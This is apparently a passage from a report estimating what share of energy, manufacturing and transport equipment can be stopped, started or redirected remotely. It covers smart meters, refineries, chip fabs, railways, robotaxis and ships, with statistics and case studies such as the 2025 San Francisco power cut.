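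Smart meters can let a utility cut off a customer's electricity remotely. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 119 million smart meters in 2022, or 72% of all US electricity meters. At most that share can be disconnected remotely, because a smart meter can report consumption without containing a switch. The share of electricity that can be cut off this way would be lower, because most smart meters are in homes. Meters at large factories usually have no built-in switch because the current is too high. With some designs, the utility can cut off the supply remotely but can't fully restore it, because the customer has to press a button first. Disconnecting a meter counts as stopping the utility's delivery of electricity, not as stopping the customer's business, such as a bakery.

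South Australia has gone further than most places in making rooftop solar remotely controllable. Since September 2020, the owner of a new system there has had to appoint an agent who can disconnect and reconnect it remotely. The national market operator can call for this when high solar output threatens the grid's stability, and it first did so in March 2021. Since July 2023, new systems have also had to be able to accept export limits that change during the day, which is a form of redirection as well as stopping. These rules apply to new and upgraded systems, so the share of the state's rooftop solar that can be operated remotely depends on how quickly owners replace old systems. It also depends on how many systems stay connected to the internet, and Germany's experience suggests that a good number would not respond.

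Virtual power plants use software to operate many small devices together, such as home batteries, thermostats and car chargers. In 2023 the US Department of Energy put American capacity at 30 to 60 GW, most of it from demand response, in which customers use less electricity when supplies are short. Demand response counts as remote actuation when the utility directly operates a switch on a customer's air conditioner, but not when a factory manager gets a message and decides what to turn off. The total is therefore higher than the remotely operable capacity, by an unknown amount.

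### Power stations with and without staff

Hydroelectric stations and wind farms are the most likely to have a high start share. A hydro operator can open the gates, spin up the turbine and connect it to the grid within minutes from a control centre that serves a whole river. Many smaller stations have no permanent staff. Wind farms run unattended most of the time, with technicians visiting for maintenance, and their owners and manufacturers can stop and restart turbines from distant control rooms. The perfect score of large German wind farms is consistent with this, although the test covered only turning output down.

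Gas-fired plants vary more. Small peaking plants, which run for a few hours when demand is high, are often built to be started remotely. Large combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, usually have a crew on site, as do coal plants. The German rate of 77% for conventional plants probably overstates what a remote operator could do without the crew.

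Nuclear plants, by contrast, allow very little remote operation. American rules require licensed operators in the control room at all times. They also forbid anyone to use equipment that could affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. A grid operator can ask for less output, but staff at the plant decide whether to reduce it and make the change themselves. Nuclear power supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity, so these rules alone keep the stop share of American generation well below 100%. In France, some reactors take part in automatic frequency control, in which a signal from the grid operator moves their output by a few per cent. The grid operator can therefore redirect a small part of their output remotely, but can't start or shut down the reactors this way.

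### Pipelines and platforms

Long pipelines need remote operation for the same reason as water networks. Operators in one control room may monitor thousands of kilometres of pipe, start and stop the pumps or compressors along it, and open valves to send fuel to different terminals. Because the stations work in series, a line is harder to restart than to stop. Restarting it may require operators to start several stations in the right order while keeping pressures within safe limits.

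Remotely operated valves are less common than remotely operated pumps. When a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, in 2010, control room staff could not close the nearest valves remotely, so workers had to drive to them and close them by hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

In 2022 the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, began requiring most new large pipelines to have valves that close automatically or can be closed remotely. The valves must close within 30 minutes of the operator identifying a rupture. The rule doesn't apply to most of the older network, and it doesn't guarantee remote control even on new lines, because a valve that closes by itself when the pressure drops may not accept remote commands. The share of American pipeline valves that can be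 closed remotely is not known. The regulator's accident forms record whether workers isolated the leak with a manual, automatic or remote valve, which could give the share for pipelines that have leaked, but not for all pipelines.

Oil and gas production ranges from fully remote to almost entirely manual. Wells on the seabed have to be operated remotely because operators can't stand beside them. Norway has platforms with no permanent crew. Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled oil company, runs its Oseberg H platform from another platform in the same field and sends people aboard only for maintenance. At Ivar Aasen, another Norwegian field, Aker BP moved the control room ashore to Trondheim in 2019 but kept a crew on the platform. Both platforms count as remotely operable, so counting only unstaffed platforms would understate the share that can be operated remotely.

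The United States has hundreds of thousands of small onshore wells, many of which depend on a worker who drives from one to the next. Each produces little oil, so the share of wells that can be operated remotely is probably much lower than the share of oil output that comes from such wells, though neither share is known.

### What can be stopped, started and redirected

German evidence supports a range for how much solar generation can be stopped remotely, and single estimates for other types of generation. It doesn't support an estimate of how much can be started remotely. None of the three combined shares for the energy sector is known, because calculating them would also require data on pipelines and oil and gas wells.

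| Part of the energy system | Stop | Start | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| German solar, by grid operators | 36% to 54% of capacity | Not known | Not known |
| German wind, plants over 100 kW | About 86% of capacity | Not known | Not known |
| German conventional plants over 100 kW | At most about 77% of capacity through grid operators | Not known | Not known |
| American nuclear plants | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
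| Supply to American electricity customers | At most 72% of meters in 2022 | At most 72% of meters in 2022 | Does not apply |
| Transmission grids | Not known, probably most | Not known, probably most | Not known, probably most |
| Distribution grids | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Long-distance pipelines | Not known, probably most | Not known | Not known |
| Oil and gas wells | Not known | Not known | Not known |

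## How much of manufacturing can be operated remotely?

Manufacturing has 59% of the weight in the combined share, but nobody has tested factories the way German grid operators test solar plants. The available figures count robots, computer-controlled steps and firms that own certain equipment, but they don't show whether a machine would respond to a command from outside the factory. Stopping a factory remotely is plausible wherever an outside connection carries commands, but starting one or switching it to a new product usually takes people on site.

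### Continuous and discrete production

Process plants make things that flow or come in bulk, such as petrol, ammonia, steel and cement. The material moves through pipes, furnaces or rollers, and operators control it mainly by adjusting temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Discrete factories make separate items, such as cars and phones. Machines shape the parts, and people or robots put them together. This difference matters for remote operation because valves and pumps respond to electrical signals, whereas loading a part or plugging in a cable often has to be done by hand.

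Official Chinese plans make a similar distinction. A plan for the raw materials industries, *原材料工业数字化转型工作方案（2024—2026年）* (2024), describes their production as highly continuous and their processes as complex. The equivalent plan for machinery makers, *机械工业数字化转型实施方案* (2025), describes a wide range of complicated products and a mixture of mass production and small custom batches. *“智”胜未来*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey by 洪, 孙 and colleagues (2021), places China's process industries at the forefront of the country's automation, though with large differences between firms.

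In the United States, refining, chemicals, metals, paper, glass and cement account for roughly a third of manufacturing value added. The boundary between these industries and the rest of manufacturing isn't sharp. For example, a drinks factory mixes its product in tanks, like a chemical works, and then fills separate bottles.

Some process plants need very few people to run the machines. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that a rolling mill in Donawitz, Austria, owned by the steelmaker Voestalpine, needed 14 people to make 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year. They worked at the mill, although they mostly watched screens. About 300 others worked in support jobs such as shipping and internal logistics.

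### Control rooms inside the fence

An operator in a refinery control room can change most of the plant's flows and temperatures without going outside, but the refinery counts as remotely operable only if someone off site could send the same commands. An outside connection isn't enough, because an engineer who logs in from home may have read-only access.

Industrial gas plants are an example of process plants that can be operated remotely. They cool air until it turns liquid and then separate the oxygen and nitrogen. The inputs are air and electricity, and much of the output leaves by pipe, so there is little to load or unload. In 2017 the French company Air Liquide opened a centre that could manage production remotely at 22 of its French plants. Staff still visit or work at such plants for maintenance, but operators can change a plant's output without anyone on site.

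Refineries and large chemical works have the same kind of control system but far more reasons to keep the operators on site. They contain flammable or toxic material and many more interdependent units, and control room staff direct field operators who walk around the plant, take samples and turn valves by hand. A company that needs field operators on every shift saves little by moving the control room to another city. The share of refineries that would accept a full set of commands from off site is unknown.

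### What a remote command can do in a refinery

Suppose a refinery's outside connection does carry commands. An off-site operator could then do what the control room can do, which differs by stage:

| Stage | What a command can change | What usually needs someone at the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil storage | Pumps and motor-driven valves | Hand valves on lines in occasional use |
| Furnace, which heats the crude to about 350 °C | Fuel flow and target temperature | Lighting the burners in many older furnaces |
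| Distillation column, which separates the crude by boiling point | Flows and temperatures, and so the split between petrol, diesel and other products | Preparing the column after maintenance |
| Cracking units, which break heavy oil into lighter products | Feed rate and operating temperature | Checks and hand valves during a restart |
| Blending and dispatch | Recipe, tank and pipeline | Connecting hoses to ships and loading railway wagons |

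The plant is designed to stop quickly. When a reading crosses a safety limit, the protective system automatically cuts the fuel to the furnace and stops the feed, and surplus gas goes to the flare. A manual command can trigger the same sequence. Production ends within minutes, although the equipment may take days to cool.

To restart equipment that they have opened for repairs, workers first have to remove the metal plates they bolted into the pipes to isolate it. They then flush out the air with steam or nitrogen, because a mixture of air and oil vapour can explode, and test the joints for leaks. Operators heat the unit slowly so that the metal expands evenly, while workers outside tighten bolts and drain water. The first products usually fail their quality tests and go to separate tanks.

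A unit can have hundreds of valves to set before it starts. If a remote operator controls 95% of them and the rest must be turned by hand on site, the unit's start share after a full shutdown is zero. After a brief trip, the operator may be able to restart much of the unit remotely if it is still hot and the hand valves are still in position.

US refineries took longer to restart than to shut down after a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021. Refineries nationwide fell from about 83% of capacity to 56% within two weeks, then took another four weeks to recover, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Frost damage and power shortages caused part of the delay, so these figures overstate how long an ordinary restart takes.

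Redirecting a refinery's output remotely is easier than starting the refinery remotely, but only within narrow limits. Operators can shift some output from petrol to diesel while the plant runs by changing temperatures and flows, though these changes can't convert it into a fertiliser plant.

How easily steelmaking can be stopped and restarted depends on the type of furnace. Operators can shut off the hot air to a blast furnace in minutes, but if the air stays off too long without preparation, the iron inside solidifies and recovery can take weeks. Electric arc furnaces, which make about 70% of American steel, melt scrap in batches and routinely stop between them. A crane loads the scrap for each batch, so starting one remotely requires operating the crane remotely as well as the furnace.

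### What a remote command can do in a pump factory

A factory that makes water pumps has different obstacles. Castings arrive by lorry, a machine tool cuts them to size, and assembly workers add the shaft, seal, impeller and motor. The finished pumps are then tested and boxed.

Machine tools are the easiest part of manufacturing to operate remotely. They follow programs that list their movements (numerical control), and many factories send these programs to the machines over a network. A remote command can stop the cutting, but it can start the next piece only if a person or robot has already clamped a casting in place and loaded the right cutting tools.

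If the machine has 24 castings waiting on pallets and each takes 25 minutes, it can run for ten hours with nobody there. Suppose each casting has a 1% chance of a fault that needs a person, such as a broken tool or a tangle of metal shavings. The machine then has about a 79% chance of finishing all 24 without help, which is good enough for a night shift. Its chance of running for a week without help is under 2%, even with unlimited castings.

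Assembly is harder to operate remotely. A single stopped conveyor can halt the line, so the share of assembly that can be stopped remotely may be high. But starting the line requires workers at every station where people fit flexible seals or connect wires. Where robots do the work behind a fence, safety rules add another obstacle. If anyone has opened the gate, international standards call for a manual reset by someone who can see from the reset button that nobody is inside. A remote operator can't restart the cell until someone on site has done this.

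Only some testing and inspection can be done remotely. A camera system can reject a badly machined housing, and an engineer in another country can check the image and reverse the decision. Someone on site still has to connect the hoses on the test bench, unless the factory has built a machine for that one job. Forklift drivers typically take away the boxes.

Switching the line to another product remotely depends on whether the factory already has the tooling. If the pump comes in three sizes and the line has clamps and grippers for all three, a remote command may be enough to switch between them. A fourth size needs new clamps to hold the casting, new grippers for the robots and perhaps a new mould at the foundry. Making and installing this tooling can take weeks or months, even though the new program can be sent in seconds.

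Even changes between existing products are often slow. Jiangsu, a manufacturing province in China, publishes a table that factories can use to grade themselves, *江苏省智能工厂梯度建设典型场景企业自评价参考（2025年版）* (2025). The table lists changing products without stopping the line only under the highest of four tiers. Nationally, China had 15 factories in that tier and more than 35,000 in the lowest, according to a newspaper report, *中国制造向新向优不停步* (刘, 2026).

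General Motors made a much bigger production switch in 2020, when it began making ventilators at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, about a month after starting the project. It was responding to an emergency, used another company's existing ventilator design, and needed about 1,000 workers. Little of that month's work could have been done by sending commands to machines remotely.

### What robot counts measure

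The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's association, publishes the most familiar statistics on factory automation. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than in 2024. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China.

IFR compiles these numbers from nearly all robot suppliers and national associations, and estimates how many robots are still in use. It therefore has no record of how buyers connected their robots after delivery. IFR (2026) uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes. This definition includes both a welding robot with no network connection and one that an engineer can restart from another continent.

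Robot counts also miss most of the process industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that 354,000 robots were installed in China in 2025, including 96,400 at electronics firms, 78,900 at car makers and 78,700 at metal and machinery firms. Those three mainly discrete industries took 72% of the total. A refinery might have no robots and still be far easier to operate from a screen than a car plant with a thousand.

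Dividing by employment gives robot density. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* (2026), an article in a Spanish trade publication, reports the latest IFR figures:

| Place | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
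| World | 152 | 66 |

Even South Korea has nine manufacturing employees for every robot, which makes a largely unstaffed manufacturing sector look unlikely. The ratio doesn't measure how much work people do by hand, though, because many of those employees work in offices and one robot can do the work of several people.

China's place in the table also shows how sensitive robot density is to the estimate of manufacturing employment. IFR had earlier published a density of 470 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023, which put China ahead of Germany. The new figure of 193 uses employment from China's economic census. China had around 2 million robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). That count implies 43 million manufacturing employees at a density of 470 and 104 million at 193.

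In the US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, about 2% of all firms and about 9% of manufacturers reported using robots. Those manufacturers were large and employed close to half of all manufacturing workers. The survey counted any firm with at least one robot as a user, and it did not establish whether anyone could control the robots from off site.

### Computer-controlled steps in China

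China publishes a figure that seems closer to what is needed. An industry ministry official told reporters that the numerical control rate of key processes in major industrial firms reached 68.6% at the end of 2025 (Global Times, 2026). The ministry's earlier five-year plan, *“十四五”信息化和工业化深度融合发展规划* (工业和信息化部), set a target of 68%. It also reported that the rate had risen 6.7 points in five years to reach 52.1% at the end of 2020. The rate therefore rose 16.5 points over the next five years, more than twice the earlier increase.

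A 2022 notice from the province's industry department (江苏省工业和信息化厅), *关于开展全省规模以上工业企业两化融合及数字化转型重点指标评估工作的通知*, defines the rate as an average across firms. Process manufacturers report the share of key steps that have a control system, such as a PLC or a distributed control system, and discrete manufacturers report the share with numerical control. Firms enter the data themselves on a website, and they have a reason to overstate their shares because the notice proposes using the results to help select model firms and award policy support.

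The rate includes equipment with no outside connection, such as a lathe that runs from a program on a memory card or a chemical reactor whose controls are connected only within the site. Like other figures for equipment coverage, it still gives a loose upper limit on the start share. Since the average is 68.6%, at most 68.6% of firms can have computer control of every key step. The true share is probably much lower, because it would reach the limit only if every firm had computer control of either all of its key steps or none. The limit may not hold for the share of output, because large firms may have much higher rates than small ones.

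The Jiangsu notice also defines a networking rate, the share of digital production equipment that can exchange data with a control system. This is the closest thing to an official measure of how many machine tools are on a network, but it excludes equipment that isn't digital. If 60% of a factory's machines are digital and half of those are networked, the networking rate is 50%, even though only 30% of all the machines are on a network. A networked machine also may not accept a start command, and the network may not extend beyond the factory. No official survey reports the share of machine tools that accept commands from off site.

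China's statisticians collect one number weighted by output. They use a survey form, 北京市统计局's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), to ask certain industrial firms how much of their output comes from "smart (digital)" workshops or lines. However, these are defined by technologies such as artificial intelligence and simulation, not by remote commands, and the statistical office doesn't publish the results. A separate question on the internet of things combines monitoring and remote control in one answer.

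Broader figures are even weaker evidence of how much can be operated remotely. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6% of major Chinese industrial firms had carried out digital upgrades by December 2025, but a firm can do that without making any machine remotely operable.

### Factories advertised as running without people

The best-known unattended factory belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker. In 2003 the magazine *Business 2.0* reported that robots at its complex near Mount Fuji were building about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. That is an impressive claim, and it is easiest to believe for machining. A machine that finishes a piece every 25 minutes would complete 1,728 in 30 days. To have an even chance of finishing them all without a fault, it would need to average fewer than one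 fault in about 2,500 pieces. Fanuc makes a limited range of products with equipment it designed to make them, which helps explain how it might achieve that.

The thirty-day figure is also a maximum, and it covers only part of a production system. People still have to supply the materials, repair the machines and change the tooling for a new model. The *New York Times* reported a similar division of labour in 2012 at a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands. The factory had 128 robot arms and several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many workers as a comparable Philips factory in China.

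Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, announced in 2024 that its new phone factory in Beijing could run around the clock without people on the production lines. It said the factory could make 10 million phones a year and that all the key processes were automated. Reports of the opening also gave a rate of one phone every six seconds. At that rate, a factory that never stopped would make 5.3 million phones a year, about half the advertised capacity. The two figures can't both describe the whole plant, though they may describe different parts of it. The term "key processes" also doesn't rule out people doing the other processes, either at Xiaomi's factory or in the national statistics.

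Newer plants emphasise software that coordinates machines. Simon Zhang, the chief data officer of the appliance maker Midea, told Global Times about an "intelligent agent factory" in which a central system directs people as well as robot arms, mobile robots and injection-moulding machines. Instructing a worker doesn't count as remote actuation, so the share of such a factory that someone could operate remotely may be well below the share the software coordinates.

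A factory that runs unattended might not accept remote commands. A worker could load the machines on Friday evening, start them and leave, and they could run all weekend without anyone being able to control them remotely. An unattended weekend is evidence of remote operation only if a record shows that someone elsewhere stopped, started or adjusted the machines during that time.

### Chip factories

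Semiconductor factories, or fabs, have automated product handling more fully than almost any other discrete manufacturing industry. In a modern fab, small vehicles carry silicon wafers along rails under the ceiling in sealed boxes of up to 25. Software chooses the next machine for each box, the vehicle lowers the box onto it, and the machine loads the wafers and runs the recipe it receives. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over two or three months, and in normal operation nobody needs to touch it.

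Most chip-making equipment also supports the industry's GEM standard, which includes commands to select a recipe and to start, pause or stop a run. The standard separates local control from remote control, like the switch on a Seattle pump, but "remote" here means control by the fab's central computer, which may be in the same building. Some chipmakers have moved technicians out of the clean production area into remote operations centres, often elsewhere on the same campus.

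Chip fabs still employ many people, even with automated handling. In 2024 the US government expected TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to create about 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs at three planned fabs in Arizona, or around 2,000 each. Technicians replace worn parts and recalibrate machines, and engineers investigate faulty wafers. A single step may run unattended for minutes or hours, and wafers may move between machines for days without anyone carrying them, but machines regularly go out of service and people have to get them running again.

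Restarting a whole fab is slow. During the same 2021 storm that stopped the refineries, the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas. Samsung took more than a month to return to normal production and reported that about 71,000 wafers were affected. A power cut doesn't count toward the stop share, but this one shows that a remote start command would achieve little after a complete shutdown.

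Fabs are more flexible while they are running. Software can send wafers for two different chips through the same machines and change the proportion of each, as long as engineers have already proved the recipes and the fab has the masks, the patterned plates that define each circuit. A new chip needs new masks, so software alone can't switch a fab to making it.

### What can be stopped, started and redirected

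None of the three shares is known for manufacturing, but the start share is probably below a third. Process industries account for roughly a third of American manufacturing value added, and most discrete factories need people to load or assemble something before production can begin. For the start share to reach a third, nearly every process plant would have to be capable of a full restart from off site, which is very unlikely given the refinery evidence. The estimates below are for commands from off site, and the start column assumes a complete shutdown.

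| Part of manufacturing | Stop | Start | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial gas plants | Not known, probably most | Not known | Not known, probably most, by changing the rate |
| Refineries and large chemical plants | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% | Not known |
| Steelworks | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% | Not known |
| Machining | Not known | Not known, and only with parts already loaded | Not known, and only with tooling in place |
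| Assembly | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% | Not known, probably near 0% for new products |
| Chip fabs | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% | Not known, and only for chips with existing masks |
| All manufacturing | Not known | Not known, probably below a third | Not known |

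## How much of transport and logistics can be operated remotely?

Freight is much easier to stop remotely than to move. Railway dispatchers can stop trains, and terminal operators can hold containers behind a gate. But nearly every train, truck, ship and aircraft has a driver or crew, and people handle most goods by hand at least once on the way. The main exceptions are pipelines, driverless metros and about 11,000 robotaxis.

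A factory's own equipment is everything on its site, but a transport network's includes the track, switches, locks and gates along the route as well as the vehicles. A dispatcher who blocks a line therefore counts as stopping the railway remotely. A power company that cuts off the railway's electricity does not, because it isn't operating the railway's own equipment.

### Railways

A train is unusual among vehicles because the track steers it. A dispatcher hundreds of kilometres away can send a freight train onto another line by moving a switch, the movable section of rail where two lines meet, but the driver still controls the speed.

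On lines with centralised traffic control, the dispatcher picks a route on a screen, and a computer sends the request to a cabinet beside the track. The logic there, called an interlocking, rejects the request if another train is on the route or has permission to enter it. Otherwise, a motor moves the rails, a sensor confirms that they have locked in position, and the signal changes to let the train through. The dispatcher can therefore set routes remotely, but not ones that conflict with each other.

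A railway signal counts as remote actuation where a train protection system enforces it. Otherwise, it is an instruction to the driver, much like a phone call. In the American system, positive train control, a computer on the locomotive calculates the braking distance and applies the brakes if the driver does not act in time. A dispatcher can therefore stop the train by setting the signal to stop, even if the driver does not cooperate. In the European equivalent, a control centre can also send an emergency stop message directly to the train.

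American railways finished installing positive train control on about 57,500 route miles in 2020, roughly 41% of a network of about 140,000 miles. The law required it mainly on passenger lines and on busy freight lines that carry toxic chemicals, so it covers more than 41% of traffic. The figure is also a rough proxy for the share of track under central control, though some lines have signals or positive train control but not both. On many quiet lines, dispatchers give permission to proceed by radio and crews move the switches by hand.

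Apart from some mine railways, almost no freight train can be started remotely. In 2024 the US railway regulator adopted a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. Before a train leaves the yard, workers have to couple the wagons, connect the air hoses and test the brakes. Many yard locomotives run by "remote control", but the operator usually stands beside the track with a control box, so this counts as on-site operation.

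Metros vary more in how much they rely on staff on board. On some lines the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab closes the doors and presses a button to depart. At the highest grade of automation, trains need no staff on board, and a control centre can hold them, restart them or turn them back early. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counts 2,279 km of lines at this grade at the end of 2023. They made up 11% of the world's metro length and had 9% of its metro cars.

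Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites an earlier study by the same association and a consultancy, which found only 1,686 km for 2023, or 9% of the total. Both counts predate Riyadh's driverless network, which Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* lists at 176 km. Adding Riyadh to the higher count gives 2,455 km. Even on these lines, staff sometimes have to board a broken-down train and drive it by hand.

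### Remote connections to road vehicles

People describe several very different arrangements as remotely operated vehicles:

| Arrangement | Who or what drives | What someone at a distance can do |
|---|---|---|
| Connected car | The person in the car | Read its location, lock the doors, sometimes slow it or prevent a restart |
| Driverless operation | The car's software | Set a destination, or order the car to park |
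| Remote assistance | The car's software | Answer the car's questions and suggest a route |
| Remote driving | A person elsewhere | Steer, accelerate and brake |

Most new cars have a mobile connection, but the usual remote commands, such as unlocking the doors or turning on the heating, don't affect driving. Some services do, such as one General Motors has offered since 2009 that gradually slows a stolen car while the police follow it. The share of the world's cars that a manufacturer or service company could slow or immobilise is unknown. Makers of some buses, trains and cranes can also connect remotely to the machines they have sold.

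Remote driving is rare on public roads. In Las Vegas, drivers for the German company Vay sit in an office and deliver rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves. Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven American companies.

Communication delays are one reason for low speed limits. Motional, one of the seven, told the senator's office that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to its staff and 80 to travel back. In those 380 milliseconds, a car moves 1.7 metres at 10 miles per hour and 11 metres at 65.

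Remote assistance is far more common than remote driving. An assistant might confirm that a junction is clear, but usually doesn't steer or brake. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their vehicles need this help. They also said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but American accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Remote assistants can therefore change what a car does, even if the software can reject their advice.

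Robotaxi companies don't employ enough people to drive most of their cars remotely all the time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 assistants were on duty in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Even if all of them could drive remotely, they could drive only about 2.3% of the fleet at once.

### Robotaxi and truck fleets

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, had 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Two Chinese companies report their fleet sizes in stock exchange filings. Pony AI lists 2,768 robotaxis in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and WeRide lists more than 2,300 in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

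The other large fleet is Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu. It had just over 1,000 vehicles in May 2025, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides*, but has probably grown since. Dubai Media Office (2026) reports that its rides peaked at more than 300,000 a week at the end of 2025. That would have required about 2,000 cars if each averaged 21 rides a day, as WeRide's cars in China do.

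The four companies together have about 11,000 robotaxis, or roughly one in 140,000 of the world's 1.5 billion or so motor vehicles. Some of the Chinese cars may still have a safety driver.

The remote share of road transport is close to zero, whether measured by vehicles, miles driven or miles driven with a passenger. In February 2026 Waymo had about one in 100,000 of America's registered vehicles. Its cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about one in 16,000 of the miles that Americans drive, so counting vehicles understates its share of driving. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds in state data that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

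Driverless trucks are even scarcer than robotaxis. Aurora, an American developer, expected its fleet to reach a couple of hundred by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. That would be about one for every 15,000 of the roughly three million tractor-trailers in the United States. Some trucks in such a fleet may still carry a person. Aurora previously kept an observer in the cab at a partner's request, though it promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its next trucks would not need one. A truck can be operated remotely even with an observer aboard, as long as the observer never touches the controls, just as the Ivar Aasen oil platform can be commanded from shore while a crew is aboard.

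Other operators start with private or repetitive routes. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported in late 2025 that Atlas Energy Solutions was running 10 driverless trucks made by Kodiak, and that Kodiak expected to begin long-haul driverless runs in the second half of 2026. Pony AI is starting to deploy driverless light trucks with logistics customers in large Chinese cities. These trucks replace the driver on part of the journey, but workers still load the trailers, secure the cargo and unload it.

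### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

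Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in a filing that its cars had little trouble for several hours after the first signals failed at around noon. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, the assistants fell behind, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

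Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops (an average of 1.9 per vehicle) that lasted at least two minutes and in which the vehicle met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, seems to have confused stops with vehicles when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo says that some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays, and that it can't always tell whether an assistant's help was necessary.

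More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 where someone had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, so the two accounts agree if the number was exactly 63. If no car was retrieved twice, those 63 cars were about 8% of the vehicles in the area.

These percentages understate how much the stalled cars mattered. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes to reach Waymo.

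That evening, Waymo could order many cars to park at once, but its assistants had to help stalled cars get moving one at a time. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping cars individually may therefore not have cleared a blockage, because someone would have had to move them in the right order.

Remote assistance also needs a working connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks too. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles typically pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. A robotaxi may therefore stop carrying passengers when it loses its connection, whereas a water station can keep pumping under local control.

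Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on remote assistants. It can now mark an area as without power so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. With this kind of improvement in autonomy, the cars need less remote help, but a remote operator can still tell them to do the same things.

### Traffic signals, bridges and locks

Many cities can adjust traffic signals from a control centre. Los Angeles had synchronised all of its more than 4,000 signals by 2013. The United States has more than 300,000 signals, and the share that accepts commands from a control centre is unknown. Small towns often leave each junction to run on its own timetable. At connected junctions, a separate safety device switches the lights to flashing if two crossing directions would both get a green.

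An operator can remotely turn every light on a street red, but the traffic itself isn't remotely operable, because the vehicles stop only if their drivers obey.

Bridges, locks and barriers work differently because they physically block the route. The Dutch roads and waterways agency, Rijkswaterstaat, operates many of its bridges and locks from regional control centres. By closing a lock, a remote operator can stop a barge whatever the skipper does, but can't make it set off again. There is no comparable worldwide count of locks and bridges, so their contribution to the stop share is also unknown.

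### Ships

The world has more than 100,000 merchant ships, and nearly all of them have a crew. On many, an officer on the bridge can control the main engine directly, and the engine room can run unattended overnight. But the officer is still on the ship, so this is like running a plant from an on-site control room. When a shipping company wants to change a ship's destination, it normally sends the captain a message.

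The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

- Ships with automated functions and seafarers on board
- Ships that people control from elsewhere, with seafarers on board
- Ships that people control from elsewhere, with nobody on board
- Ships that make their own decisions

A ship is remotely operable if it accepts commands from shore, whether or not seafarers are on board. The International Maritime Organization scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships for adoption in May 2026, and planned to bring a mandatory code into force in 2032. Its members have agreed that a human master must be responsible for each of these ships, but need not be on board.

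The best-known attempt to run a cargo ship without a crew is the Yara Birkeland, a small electric container ship that began commercial service in Norway in 2022. It started with a crew, which its owner planned to remove in stages. It holds about 120 standard containers, while the largest container ships hold more than 24,000. A few remotely operated vessels do survey work and inspect offshore equipment, but they carry no freight.

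Ships are harder to operate remotely on long voyages than on short ones because machinery can fail far from any technician. A remote operations centre can take over navigation, but this doesn't replace the crew's other work, such as repairing machinery, tying up the ship, inspecting the cargo and fighting fires.

### Aircraft and control towers

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft but operate almost none of them. A controller tells the pilot to turn or descend, and the pilot decides whether it is safe and moves the controls. Some controllers send text messages instead of speaking, but the pilot still has to accept the message and act on it. The definition of remote actuation excludes both spoken and text instructions because the pilot carries them out, just as it excludes a phone call to a worker who turns a valve.

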